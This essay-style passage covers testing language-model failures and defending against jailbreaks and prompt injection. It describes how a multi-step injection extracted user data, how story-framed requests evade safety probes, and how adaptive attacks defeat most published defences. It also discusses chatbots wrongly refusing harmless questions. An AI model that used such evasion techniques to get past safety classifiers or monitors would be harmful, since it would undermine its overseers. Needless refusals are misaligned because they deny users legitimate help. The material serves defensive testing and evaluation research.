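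*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to harmless questions that chatbots wrongly refuse. The method reduced one question, about how to kill a Python process running in the background, to the word "kill". The chatbot answered the question once the researchers changed that word to "terminate". To keep the shortened prompts readable, they removed whole sentences first and single words only when one sentence was left. A small judge model classified each reply as a refusal or not.

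Reduction can also go wrong unnoticed, because the shorter input may fail for a different reason. Zeller and Hildebrandt call this the precision effect. In one of their tests, 1,000 random characters crashed a Unix program. The loop cut the input to two characters, but these caused a different crash. When they counted a test as a failure only if the program crashed at the same point by the same route, the loop stopped at 60 characters. A language model has no crash location to compare. A chatbot that receives only the word "kill" may well be cautious for a reason unrelated to Python.

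Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe each fragment as one sufficient trigger but not the only cause. When they rewrote only the fragments in the full prompts, wrongful refusals fell by an average of 69%, so in most cases the loop had found something relevant.

Random outputs cause a second problem, because the original method assumes that an input either always fails or never does. At a 2% failure rate, each test in the loop needs about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so a reduction with 82 tests would need more than 12,000. Even then, seeing at least one failure doesn't show that the rate is unchanged. If removing the apology lowers the rate from 2% to 0.5%, 149 attempts would still produce a failure about half the time, and the loop would then discard the apology as irrelevant even though it made the failure four times as likely. The engineer has to compare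 rates instead, and needs roughly 850 attempts at each version to have a good chance of telling 2% from 0.5%.

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable token each time. That works for a refusal that happens on nearly every attempt, but a mistake that occurs 2% of the time is usually not the most probable reply, so it would probably never appear at temperature zero.

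### What one prompt leaves out of a long session

Turning a failure into a short test loses more information when the failure comes from an agent. Suppose the shop's next assistant can issue refunds itself. In a 40-step session, it looks up the order, searches the policy, writes to the warehouse and wrongly refunds the opened earphones. An engineer reduces this session to one question, whether a customer can return opened earphones. The assistant answers it correctly a thousand times, so the test doesn't reproduce the failure.

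The original failure may have depended on things that are no longer in the test:

- The policy search may have returned last year's Christmas page, when the shop accepted opened goods.
- The agent may have written "customer is eligible" in its notes at step 9 and relied on them from then on.
- The order record may have wrongly listed the earphones as unopened.
- The session gave the agent 40 opportunities to go wrong. A mistake with a 0.1% chance at each step has almost a 4% chance of happening somewhere in the session.

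A single prompt also shows only what the assistant writes, so it can't show whether any money left the shop's account.

Some attacks work only as a sequence of steps. In one Microsoft operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the testers first wrote prompt injections in a less widely used language to find the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing any one step alone would not have revealed the theft. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, because attacks on a model alone may not carry over to the product, and testing only the model misses weaknesses in the other components.

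Replaying the whole session is also difficult. Mozilla could start from the same state each time, but the shop's stock and orders change constantly. Once the agent takes a different step from the recorded one, the recorded tool results no longer apply. The shop would need a simulated copy of its systems with test orders.

A quicker compromise is to stop the session just before the mistake, save everything in the model's input at that point, and test only the next action. The test keeps the old policy page and the mistaken note, and the engineer can repeat it hundreds of times. It doesn't show how the note got there or whether the agent would have corrected itself later, so she should store the full session with the short test. Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz*, from the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, describes the same practice for crash reports, which typically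 include both the original test case and the reduced one.

### Varying it

A stored prompt tests only one wording. Fuzzers deal with this by using saved inputs as seeds. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, says that its fuzzer, libFuzzer, randomly changes inputs from a stored collection. If a changed input makes the program run code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. The collection also serves as a regression check, since every stored input should still run without problems.

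With language models, there is no equally simple sign that a variant has reached something new, so people have to decide what to vary. In the refund case, the engineer might change the product, the reason for returning it, the length of the conversation, and whether the assistant has just apologised. Google's guide recommends writing a few dozen examples by hand for each category and expanding the set with software, while varying the examples' tone, sentence structure, length and word choice.

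Varying a prompt can find failures that the original wording misses. Moshood and colleagues tested two models, both of which refused more than 95% of the original requests. They varied the requests in seven ways, including synonyms, added or deleted adjectives, paraphrases and switches between "I" and "someone". Of the 167 combinations of model and request in which the model had refused the original, 11 had at least one variant that produced a confirmed failure.

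But a change of wording can also change the right answer. If software turns "opened" into "unopened", a promise of a refund is correct, and a test that expects a refusal will wrongly report a failure. Many of the 312 flags arose this way. In a random sample of 150 variants, 89% kept the original purpose, but only 28% of the flagged variants did. The models were more likely to answer variants that had become harmless, so selecting apparent failures also selected faulty tests. Somebody therefore has to check each variant that seems to cause a failure, not just a random sample.

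### Grouping it with similar cases

After the search and the variations, the shop may have 200 conversations with false refund promises. Counting each one as a separate problem would exaggerate the number of faults and make any rare fault hard to notice.

ClusterFuzz groups crashes by what Google's *Glossary* calls the crash state, a signature made from the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. It treats crashes with the same signature as duplicates. An AI assistant's false promise has no such signature, so promises that look alike may have different causes. The assistant might promise one refund because it read an old policy page and another because it had just apologised.

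Atreja and colleagues have a language model sort failures into groups and mark each group as fixable by training or as external, with causes such as badly designed prompts or ambiguous inputs. For each fixable group, the system writes new inputs designed to trigger the suspected weakness and tries them on the deployed model. If the model confuses two labels, for example, the new inputs fall close to the boundary between them. This step separates a repeatable weakness from a few unlucky outputs.

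The shop can do the same by hand. If replacing the old policy page stops half of the conversations from producing false promises, those failures belong in one group and can be fixed without changing the model. The shop can then test whether an apology causes the other half by adding one to conversations that went well.

### Writing the pass condition

The engineer now has to write down what counts as a correct reply. A rule that the assistant must repeat a particular sentence would fail many good answers, and a rule that it must avoid the word "refund" would fail a reply that correctly says no refund is available. For the refund case, a reasonable pass condition has several parts:

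- The reply does not promise or imply a refund.
- It explains that the shop takes back opened earphones only if they are faulty.
- It answers the question and does not simply refuse to discuss returns.
- The assistant does not use the refund tool, if it has one.

Ordinary code can check the last item exactly, but the others need a person or a judge model. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhiyin Zhou (2026), who did not work on the delta debugging study, recommends this kind of check for clinical research software and similar products. Zhou compares each new version with the last by checking for broken constraints, such as a wrong value or a weaker refusal, rather than requiring identical text.

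The pass condition must also match the claim under test. Moshood and colleagues found 56 safety claims in parts of the two models' system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and test results. They judged that prompts could test only 29 of the claims, and that a refusal was the right result to look for in only 11. One claim was that a model would occasionally comply with extreme misuse, so a test in which the model complied would be consistent with it.

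Since the assistant's replies vary, the pass condition also needs a number of attempts and a limit on failures. Requiring 149 attempts without a failure gives a 95% chance of detecting the old 2% failure rate if it persists. But if the repaired assistant still fails once in a thousand attempts, it will fail this test about 14% of the time. Allowing one failure in 236 attempts reduces that to about 2% and is just as good at detecting the old failure rate.

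A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 12 of the 236 replies even if all of them were correct, so a person has to read the flagged replies before anyone counts them. Reading a dozen short replies takes only a few minutes.

### Storing it as a regression test

A regression test needs a second test that checks for the opposite mistake. Telling the assistant never to offer a refund is the simplest way to stop false refund promises, but the assistant would then pass every variant of the stored case while turning away customers whose earphones are faulty.

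Atreja and colleagues' system checks each retrained model against two sets of tests. One contains the recorded failures, and the other contains a sample of inputs that the old model handled correctly, chosen to cover its existing strengths. By default, the system accepts the retrained model only if the model scores at least 96% on the first set and gets no more than two answers wrong on the second. The system then repeats the check with the test sets from the previous round, in case the latest repair has undone an earlier one.

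They tried this on a model that sorts customer requests into 30 categories, using a public dataset run through their own platform. The records contained 453 failures and 2,546 correct answers. Retraining raised accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%. A second round of retraining lowered it to 98.5%, so the system went back to the version from the first round.

The limit of two wrong answers works for a classifier that gives the same label every time, but it would be too strict for a chatbot. If each of 1,000 stored conversations has a 0.5% chance of failing, about five will fail in an average run, and an unchanged model would pass only about one time in eight. The shop would do better to compare failure rates over many attempts.

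The failure set is also weaker evidence if the model has been retrained on it. Atreja and colleagues describe a method for deployed models that retrains on data that include corrected versions of recorded failures, then tests on the complete set of recorded failures. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorised answers. Their main series of experiments avoids this by setting aside 30% of the records for testing. The shop could likewise keep some variants of the refund conversation out of any training data.

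Zhou's framework describes how teams can build up such tests. In an exploration stage, testers or automated tools look for inputs that break the product's rules. In a consolidation stage, the team sorts the successful inputs, turns some into repeatable tests, and adds them to permanent collections for facts, policy or privacy. The most valuable cases form a small, frozen suite that runs again whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. Zhou developed the framework from published research and work on one clinical research product, and does not measure how many failures it prevents.

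The list of triggers is still useful because most of them don't change the shop's own code. A new set of policy pages could bring back the false promise even if no engineer changed the assistant. ClusterFuzz reruns each unfixed case against the newest build every day, but that would be expensive for a test that needs 236 replies from a paid model. The shop could run a small sample daily and the whole test after each change Zhou lists.

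Each stored test should also cite the version of the policy it enforces. If the shop starts accepting opened earphones next year, the assistant's correct answers will fail the test until somebody rewrites the pass condition.

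## How well do past failures predict and prevent new ones?

The shop's refund test shows whether one old mistake has come back. After a few years, a company may have thousands of such tests, along with logs of real attacks. It can use this record to train a model or a filter, or to try to estimate how likely the next attack is to be of a kind it has never seen. Both uses work only if new failures resemble old ones. That is a fair assumption about customers, who will probably ask much the same questions next month, but attackers can change what they send as soon as the defence changes.

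### Training on recorded attacks

The early evidence was encouraging. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe how Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say harmful things. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is. The workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of assistant, each in three sizes:

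- a plain language model
- the same model with a long prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- rejection sampling, in which the prompted model writes 16 replies and the scoring model throws out the 14 most harmful
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to write replies that score well

Only the rejection-sampling and RLHF models used the red-team data. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they gave evasive answers. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other types showed no trend with size. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a short memo on the same work, describes the models that used red-team data as "in general, less susceptible to attack".

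This was a fairly demanding test, because the workers wrote new attacks on the defended models without knowing which type they faced. But the attackers came from the same pool as the people who had supplied the training data, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, so a model could have done well partly by learning the habits of a few dozen people. The models are also more than four years old.

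The study also provided early evidence that fixed tests can overstate a model's safety. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that the long prompt of good examples made a model much safer. But when people attacked the models, those given the long prompt were not significantly harder to break than those without it.

### Adapting after one example

Retraining a whole model takes time, and an effective jailbreak can spread within hours. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a different approach, in which the developer accepts that some attacks will get through, watches for them and quickly blocks the whole family of similar attacks.

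Researchers took six published jailbreak strategies and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at many different harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations and harmless queries from real users to build five kinds of defence. The best was a retrained classifier that screens each prompt.

This defence cut the success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the defender had not seen by a factor of more than 15. For example, the defender saw requests in two simple codes and then faced requests in Morse code. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Without them, an average of 12% of all the test attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier trained on the full number of imitations. The classifier refused only slightly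 more harmless queries than before.

This is probably the best evidence that a record of past attacks can stop attacks that are not in it. But the protection was much weaker against the altered versions than against close copies, and the researchers chose the altered versions in advance. Nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who knew about the method might try this.

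They also say the plan makes sense only if the developer can notice a new jailbreak soon after people start using it and update the system quickly, and if each failure does little harm by itself. A developer has time to respond when a chatbot swears at a few customers, but not when it gives one person workable instructions for a weapon.

### Classifiers that meet a new kind of input

Google DeepMind studied the same problem for a classifier it wanted to use in a real product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because Gemini computes this activity anyway, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read every prompt.

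The prompts that people send to a product can differ a lot from those in the training data. The researchers therefore measured how many attacks each classifier missed on several kinds of input:

| Kind of attack prompt | Simple probe | Probe the team selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that turns malicious over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
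| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Some of the long prompts contained nearly a million tokens, mostly ordinary computer code, so a harmful request of a few dozen tokens hardly changed the average. The selected probe uses the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens in the prompt, which the surrounding code cannot dilute. Neither probe had trained on long prompts. The improvement came from working out why the simple probe failed, which is more useful than just adding the failure to a list. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost about 22 times as much.

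The last two rows matter most for predicting new attacks. The selected probe had not been trained on either set, and it missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks but 42.5% of the stories. This is probably because many known jailbreaks add text to a request but leave it recognisable, whereas a story hides it. A team that had tested only known jailbreaks would have thought the probe caught nearly all attacks. The researchers call the stories "adaptive red teaming", but a language model wrote each one in a single attempt, so a persistent attacker could presumably do better.

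Of the two better classifiers, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more of the stories but wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless cybersecurity questions, about twice the selected probe's rate. The researchers lowered the overall error by letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Flash. Google now uses probes in Gemini, partly because of this work, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

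### Attackers who respond to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested what such attackers can do against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or with general-purpose search programs that were not adapted to the defence.

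Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences using programs that repeatedly modified an attack based on how the defended system responded. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

The defences trained on attacks did no better than the others. The fixed attacks in the agent benchmark AgentDojo got past MetaSecAlign, which protects agents from prompt injection, 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks in the same setting got past it 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which was trained to resist jailbreaks, failed every time. Four defences were separate detectors, and at least three of them were trained on known attacks. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

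Nasr and colleagues explain this as overfitting, which means learning the details of the training examples and missing the general pattern. In most uses of machine learning, an overfitted model is still partly useful because many new cases resemble the old ones. For example, people don't invent new kinds of blur to get past a filter for blurred photographs. But an attacker searches specifically for what the training examples left out.

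Researchers found some years ago that training image classifiers on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection. Recomputing the alterations against the current model at every training step did help, but only against the type of alteration used. This method is harder to apply to language models because nobody has an equally reliable way to compute the worst possible prompt.

The experiment favoured the attackers in some ways. They had plenty of computing power and could see the confidence score of any detector they faced, which a company could hide. Nasr and colleagues studied whether the defences could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need, so their figures are a poor estimate of what an ordinary criminal would achieve.

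In other ways, the programs may have understated the danger. In one group of tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat their programs as a new fixed test. A failed attack does not prove that a defence is sound, however hard the evaluator tried.

### Old and adaptive attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

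More recent models show the same contrast on a smaller scale. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. Franco counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
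|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, well-known disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Strongest adaptive attack | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The first row understates the success of the old attacks because it counts attempts rather than requests. Franco tried six disguises on each request, while the adaptive attack counted once per request however many versions it tried. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 could have involved as many as 80 different requests, or 1.0% of all requests. In that case, the adaptive attack was about eight times as successful, rather than fifty. For Fable 5, the same adjustment leaves the adaptive attack more than twenty times as successful.

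Even so, old disguises no longer work well against these models. The developer may have learned from them, but the study can't distinguish that effect from general improvements in training.

The adaptive rates are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached. Franco used general-purpose attack programs that made only a few rounds of attempts, whereas Nasr's team tuned its attacks to each defence and had much larger budgets. The judge panel also saw only the answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, so Franco treats the rates as lower bounds.

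The version history makes it hard to forecast from past results. Across the two types of attack that all three models faced, the success rate fell from 5.8% for Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, however, the strongest attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the size of these changes is uncertain. But nobody could have predicted from Fable 5's good results that a single rewording would succeed so much more often against its successor.

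A model can also look robust because it often declines to reply. Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the attacks in those two types, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded about 10% of the time against each model.

### Systems that did better under attack

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026, uses only known techniques. Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent each one to eight open-weight systems, first plainly and then in versions disguised with published jailbreaks. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones.

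That average combines three smaller systems, which had a mean gap of about 21 points, with five larger ones, which must have had a mean gap of about zero if every system counts equally. Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

Maple and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for this odd result:

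- The system may have recognised the form of a known jailbreak and refused because of the form, whatever the request was.
- It may have failed to understand a disguised request, and so answered harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety.
- The automatic judges may have failed to decode a disguised answer and marked it safe.
- The system may really be more robust.

The published results don't show which is right. Part of the difference could also be chance, since each system's result on the plain requests is based on only 264 responses. At a true rate of 11%, random variation could move that result by three or four points.

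If the systems had learned to recognize only the form of known jailbreaks, their good scores would be weak evidence that they could stop new ones. They would also annoy innocent users, such as a novelist who asks a chatbot to play a villain, a form that many jailbreaks share. Researchers could check for this by putting harmless requests, such as one for a bread recipe, into the same disguises and seeing whether the systems refuse them.

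The attack categories offer some weak clues. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and requests inside a rigid output format 32.8%. Encodings, small changes to spelling or wording, and direct orders to ignore the rules produced only 12.0% to 14.9%. Safety training may now cover these last attacks, but it is equally possible that some systems could not decode the requests.

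The judges' errors make all these numbers less exact. In a check against human labels, the judges marked 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judges would then have marked at least 37.9% of all responses unsafe, and the reported share is only 18.65%. The human-checked sample was presumably harder to judge than the rest, so nobody can use its error rates to correct the headline figures.

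MLCommons keeps the exact attack prompts in its test secret so that developers can't train on them, but developers can still train on the published techniques behind them. A good score could come from that training, which is useful against attackers who copy those techniques but of unknown value against others.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of attack

A company with a log of attacks can use a simple method to estimate how much it has missed. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good first developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) traces the published version to a 1953 paper by Good. Ecologists use the method to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't yet seen.

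Suppose a company has logged 1,000 attacks and sorted them into classes. Some classes contain dozens of attacks, but 60 contain only one. If an analyst takes one attack out of the log at random, the remaining 999 will contain another of the same class unless it was one of those 60. So the chance that the removed attack looks new to the rest of the log is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The next attack to arrive is in almost the same position as the one the analyst removed, so the chance that it belongs to a new class is also about 6%. In general,

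chance of a new class ≈ f₁ ÷ n

where f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and n is the number of attacks in the log.

You can use the formula without knowing how many classes exist or how common each one is. If most classes have turned up repeatedly, the log probably covers most of what people are sending. If many have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all.

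Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the method into software testing by treating each input from a fuzzer like an animal in a survey. The species might be the path that the input takes through the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how this helps when a fuzzer has found no errors. A first error would be a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes an error is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species.

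Böhme tested two such estimates and a forecasting method on six programs, using about eight months of computing time in total. They were reasonably accurate, and their errors shrank as the fuzzer generated more inputs.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to users instead of fuzzers. If each report is an encounter between one user and one defect, the formula estimates the chance that the next user will encounter a defect that testing missed. The estimate tends to be slightly too high, because some classes seen once are common and appeared only once by chance.

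The "upper bound" in the paper's title holds on average, so any single estimate can still be too low. In one of the paper's simulations, a program had 20 equally common defects and users had sent 25 reports. The estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the simulated samples. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%.

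The method also depends on what goes into the log. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public archives of software defects, because people usually file a defect once, however many users run into it. An archive that covers many releases also mixes several populations. Public databases of AI vulnerabilities have the same problems. In a database with one entry for each jailbreak, every class appears once, so the formula gives 100%.

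The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides attacks into classes. At its most detailed level, the MLCommons taxonomy has 17 classes and the one by Iyer and colleagues has 507, partly because the second divides attacks more finely. If the company used finer classes, the 60 that appeared once might become 300, and the estimate would rise to 30% without any change in the attacks. The estimate doesn't measure harm either. The next new class could be harmless, or it could let an attacker empty a customer's bank account.

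### How an attacker breaks the estimate

The calculation assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the first 1,000. That might be roughly true for the shop's accidental failures, because customers don't study the list of known refund mistakes and look for a different one. As long as the assistant and the policy stay the same, 6% would be a sensible forecast.

Now suppose the company blocks every class of attack in its log. People who only copy old prompts will carry on sending them and fail. Others will notice that the old prompts no longer work and deliberately try something else. If a share a of attacks comes from people who avoid every known class, and the rest arrive as before, the chance that the next attack is of a new class becomes

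a + (1 − a) × 0.06

If a, the share of attacks from people who avoid known classes, is 10%, the chance is about 15%. It rises to 53% if a is 50%, and to 100% if a is 100%. We can't estimate a from the log, because the log records what attackers did before the block. If the filter works perfectly on the known classes, every attack that gets through belongs to a new class, whatever a is.

An attacker doesn't need to know what is in the log. The programs that Nasr and colleagues used dropped whatever the defence stopped and kept whatever worked, so they moved away from the blocked classes of attack. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones, so a forecast based on fixed attacks can be badly wrong.

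Böhme's fuzzer also changed its behaviour as it ran, and the estimates still held, but the program and the search strategy stayed the same throughout. The company's attackers change their strategy in response to changes in its defence. Recalculating the estimate after each change would help, but the company would have to wait each time for a new log to build up.

Copied attacks distort the estimate in the other direction. Suppose one jailbreak in the log becomes famous and 1,000 people try it. The log now has 2,000 attacks but still only about 60 classes seen once, so the estimate halves to about 3%, even though people are inventing new attacks as often as before. Competition logs can have a similar problem, since one contestant may submit dozens of nearly identical entries.

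The company can reduce this distortion by counting each attacker once per class. It can also watch how the estimate changes from week to week. If the number of classes seen only once suddenly rises, somebody may be exploring new attacks, and that is worth investigating even if the estimate is unreliable.

### Stopping copied attacks

Blocking old attacks is still useful because many people who misuse a chatbot paste in a prompt they found online. One of the most effective prompts in the 2023 collection of shared jailbreaks stayed online for months, so a developer who had blocked it promptly would have stopped many copied attacks.

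The evidence that defences can stop copies of past attacks is fairly good. In Franco's study, the old disguises succeeded in at most 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. DeepMind's selected probe caught almost 98% of publicly known jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because detectors can block some unsophisticated attacks.

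Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a cyberattack, 900 of them with a known jailbreak and 100 with a story of their own. At the DeepMind probe's miss rates, it would miss about 22 of the first group and 42 of the second, so 64 requests would get past it instead of 1,000. But about two-thirds of those 64 would come from the 100 people who wrote something new, and they may well be the more determined and skilful ones. Whether the reduction is good enough depends on how much harm one successful request can do.

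The evidence that blocking old attacks makes new ones harder is weaker. Some defences did slow the attackers in Nasr's study. MELON, which looks for signs of prompt injection by running the model a second time with a different task, let through 76% of attacks by a program that did not know how MELON worked, and 95% once the program did know. An attacker who has to find out how a defence works therefore has more to do. Peng's results with altered attacks also suggest this, since slightly changing a known jailbreak was usually not enough to get past the retrained classifier.

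Franco's results count against the claim that blocking old attacks makes new ones harder to carry out. Successful adaptive attacks usually worked within the first one or two rounds of attempts, without a human expert. About half of the successes of the strongest attack on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round. If new attacks had become harder, success would probably have taken longer. The extra effort may fall on the person who builds the attack program, while everyone who uses it afterwards needs very little.

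None of these studies measured how much more time or money attackers needed after a developer blocked the known attacks. A researcher could measure this by giving two similar groups of attackers the same budget and the same model, but adding a filter for known attacks to only one group's copy.

Defences against old attacks also block some harmless requests. The DeepMind probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. Peng and colleagues found that all five of their defences increased refusals of harmless queries, though only slightly for the best one. A developer who adds a new block after every incident and never removes any will gradually make the product worse for legitimate users.

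Developers can also use stored attacks to catch their own mistakes. If a new version of a model becomes much easier to fool with a simple rewording, as Fable 5.1 apparently did, the developer can find out before release by running the same kind of rewordings on both versions and comparing the results. This works even if the old attacks don't predict what attackers will invent next.
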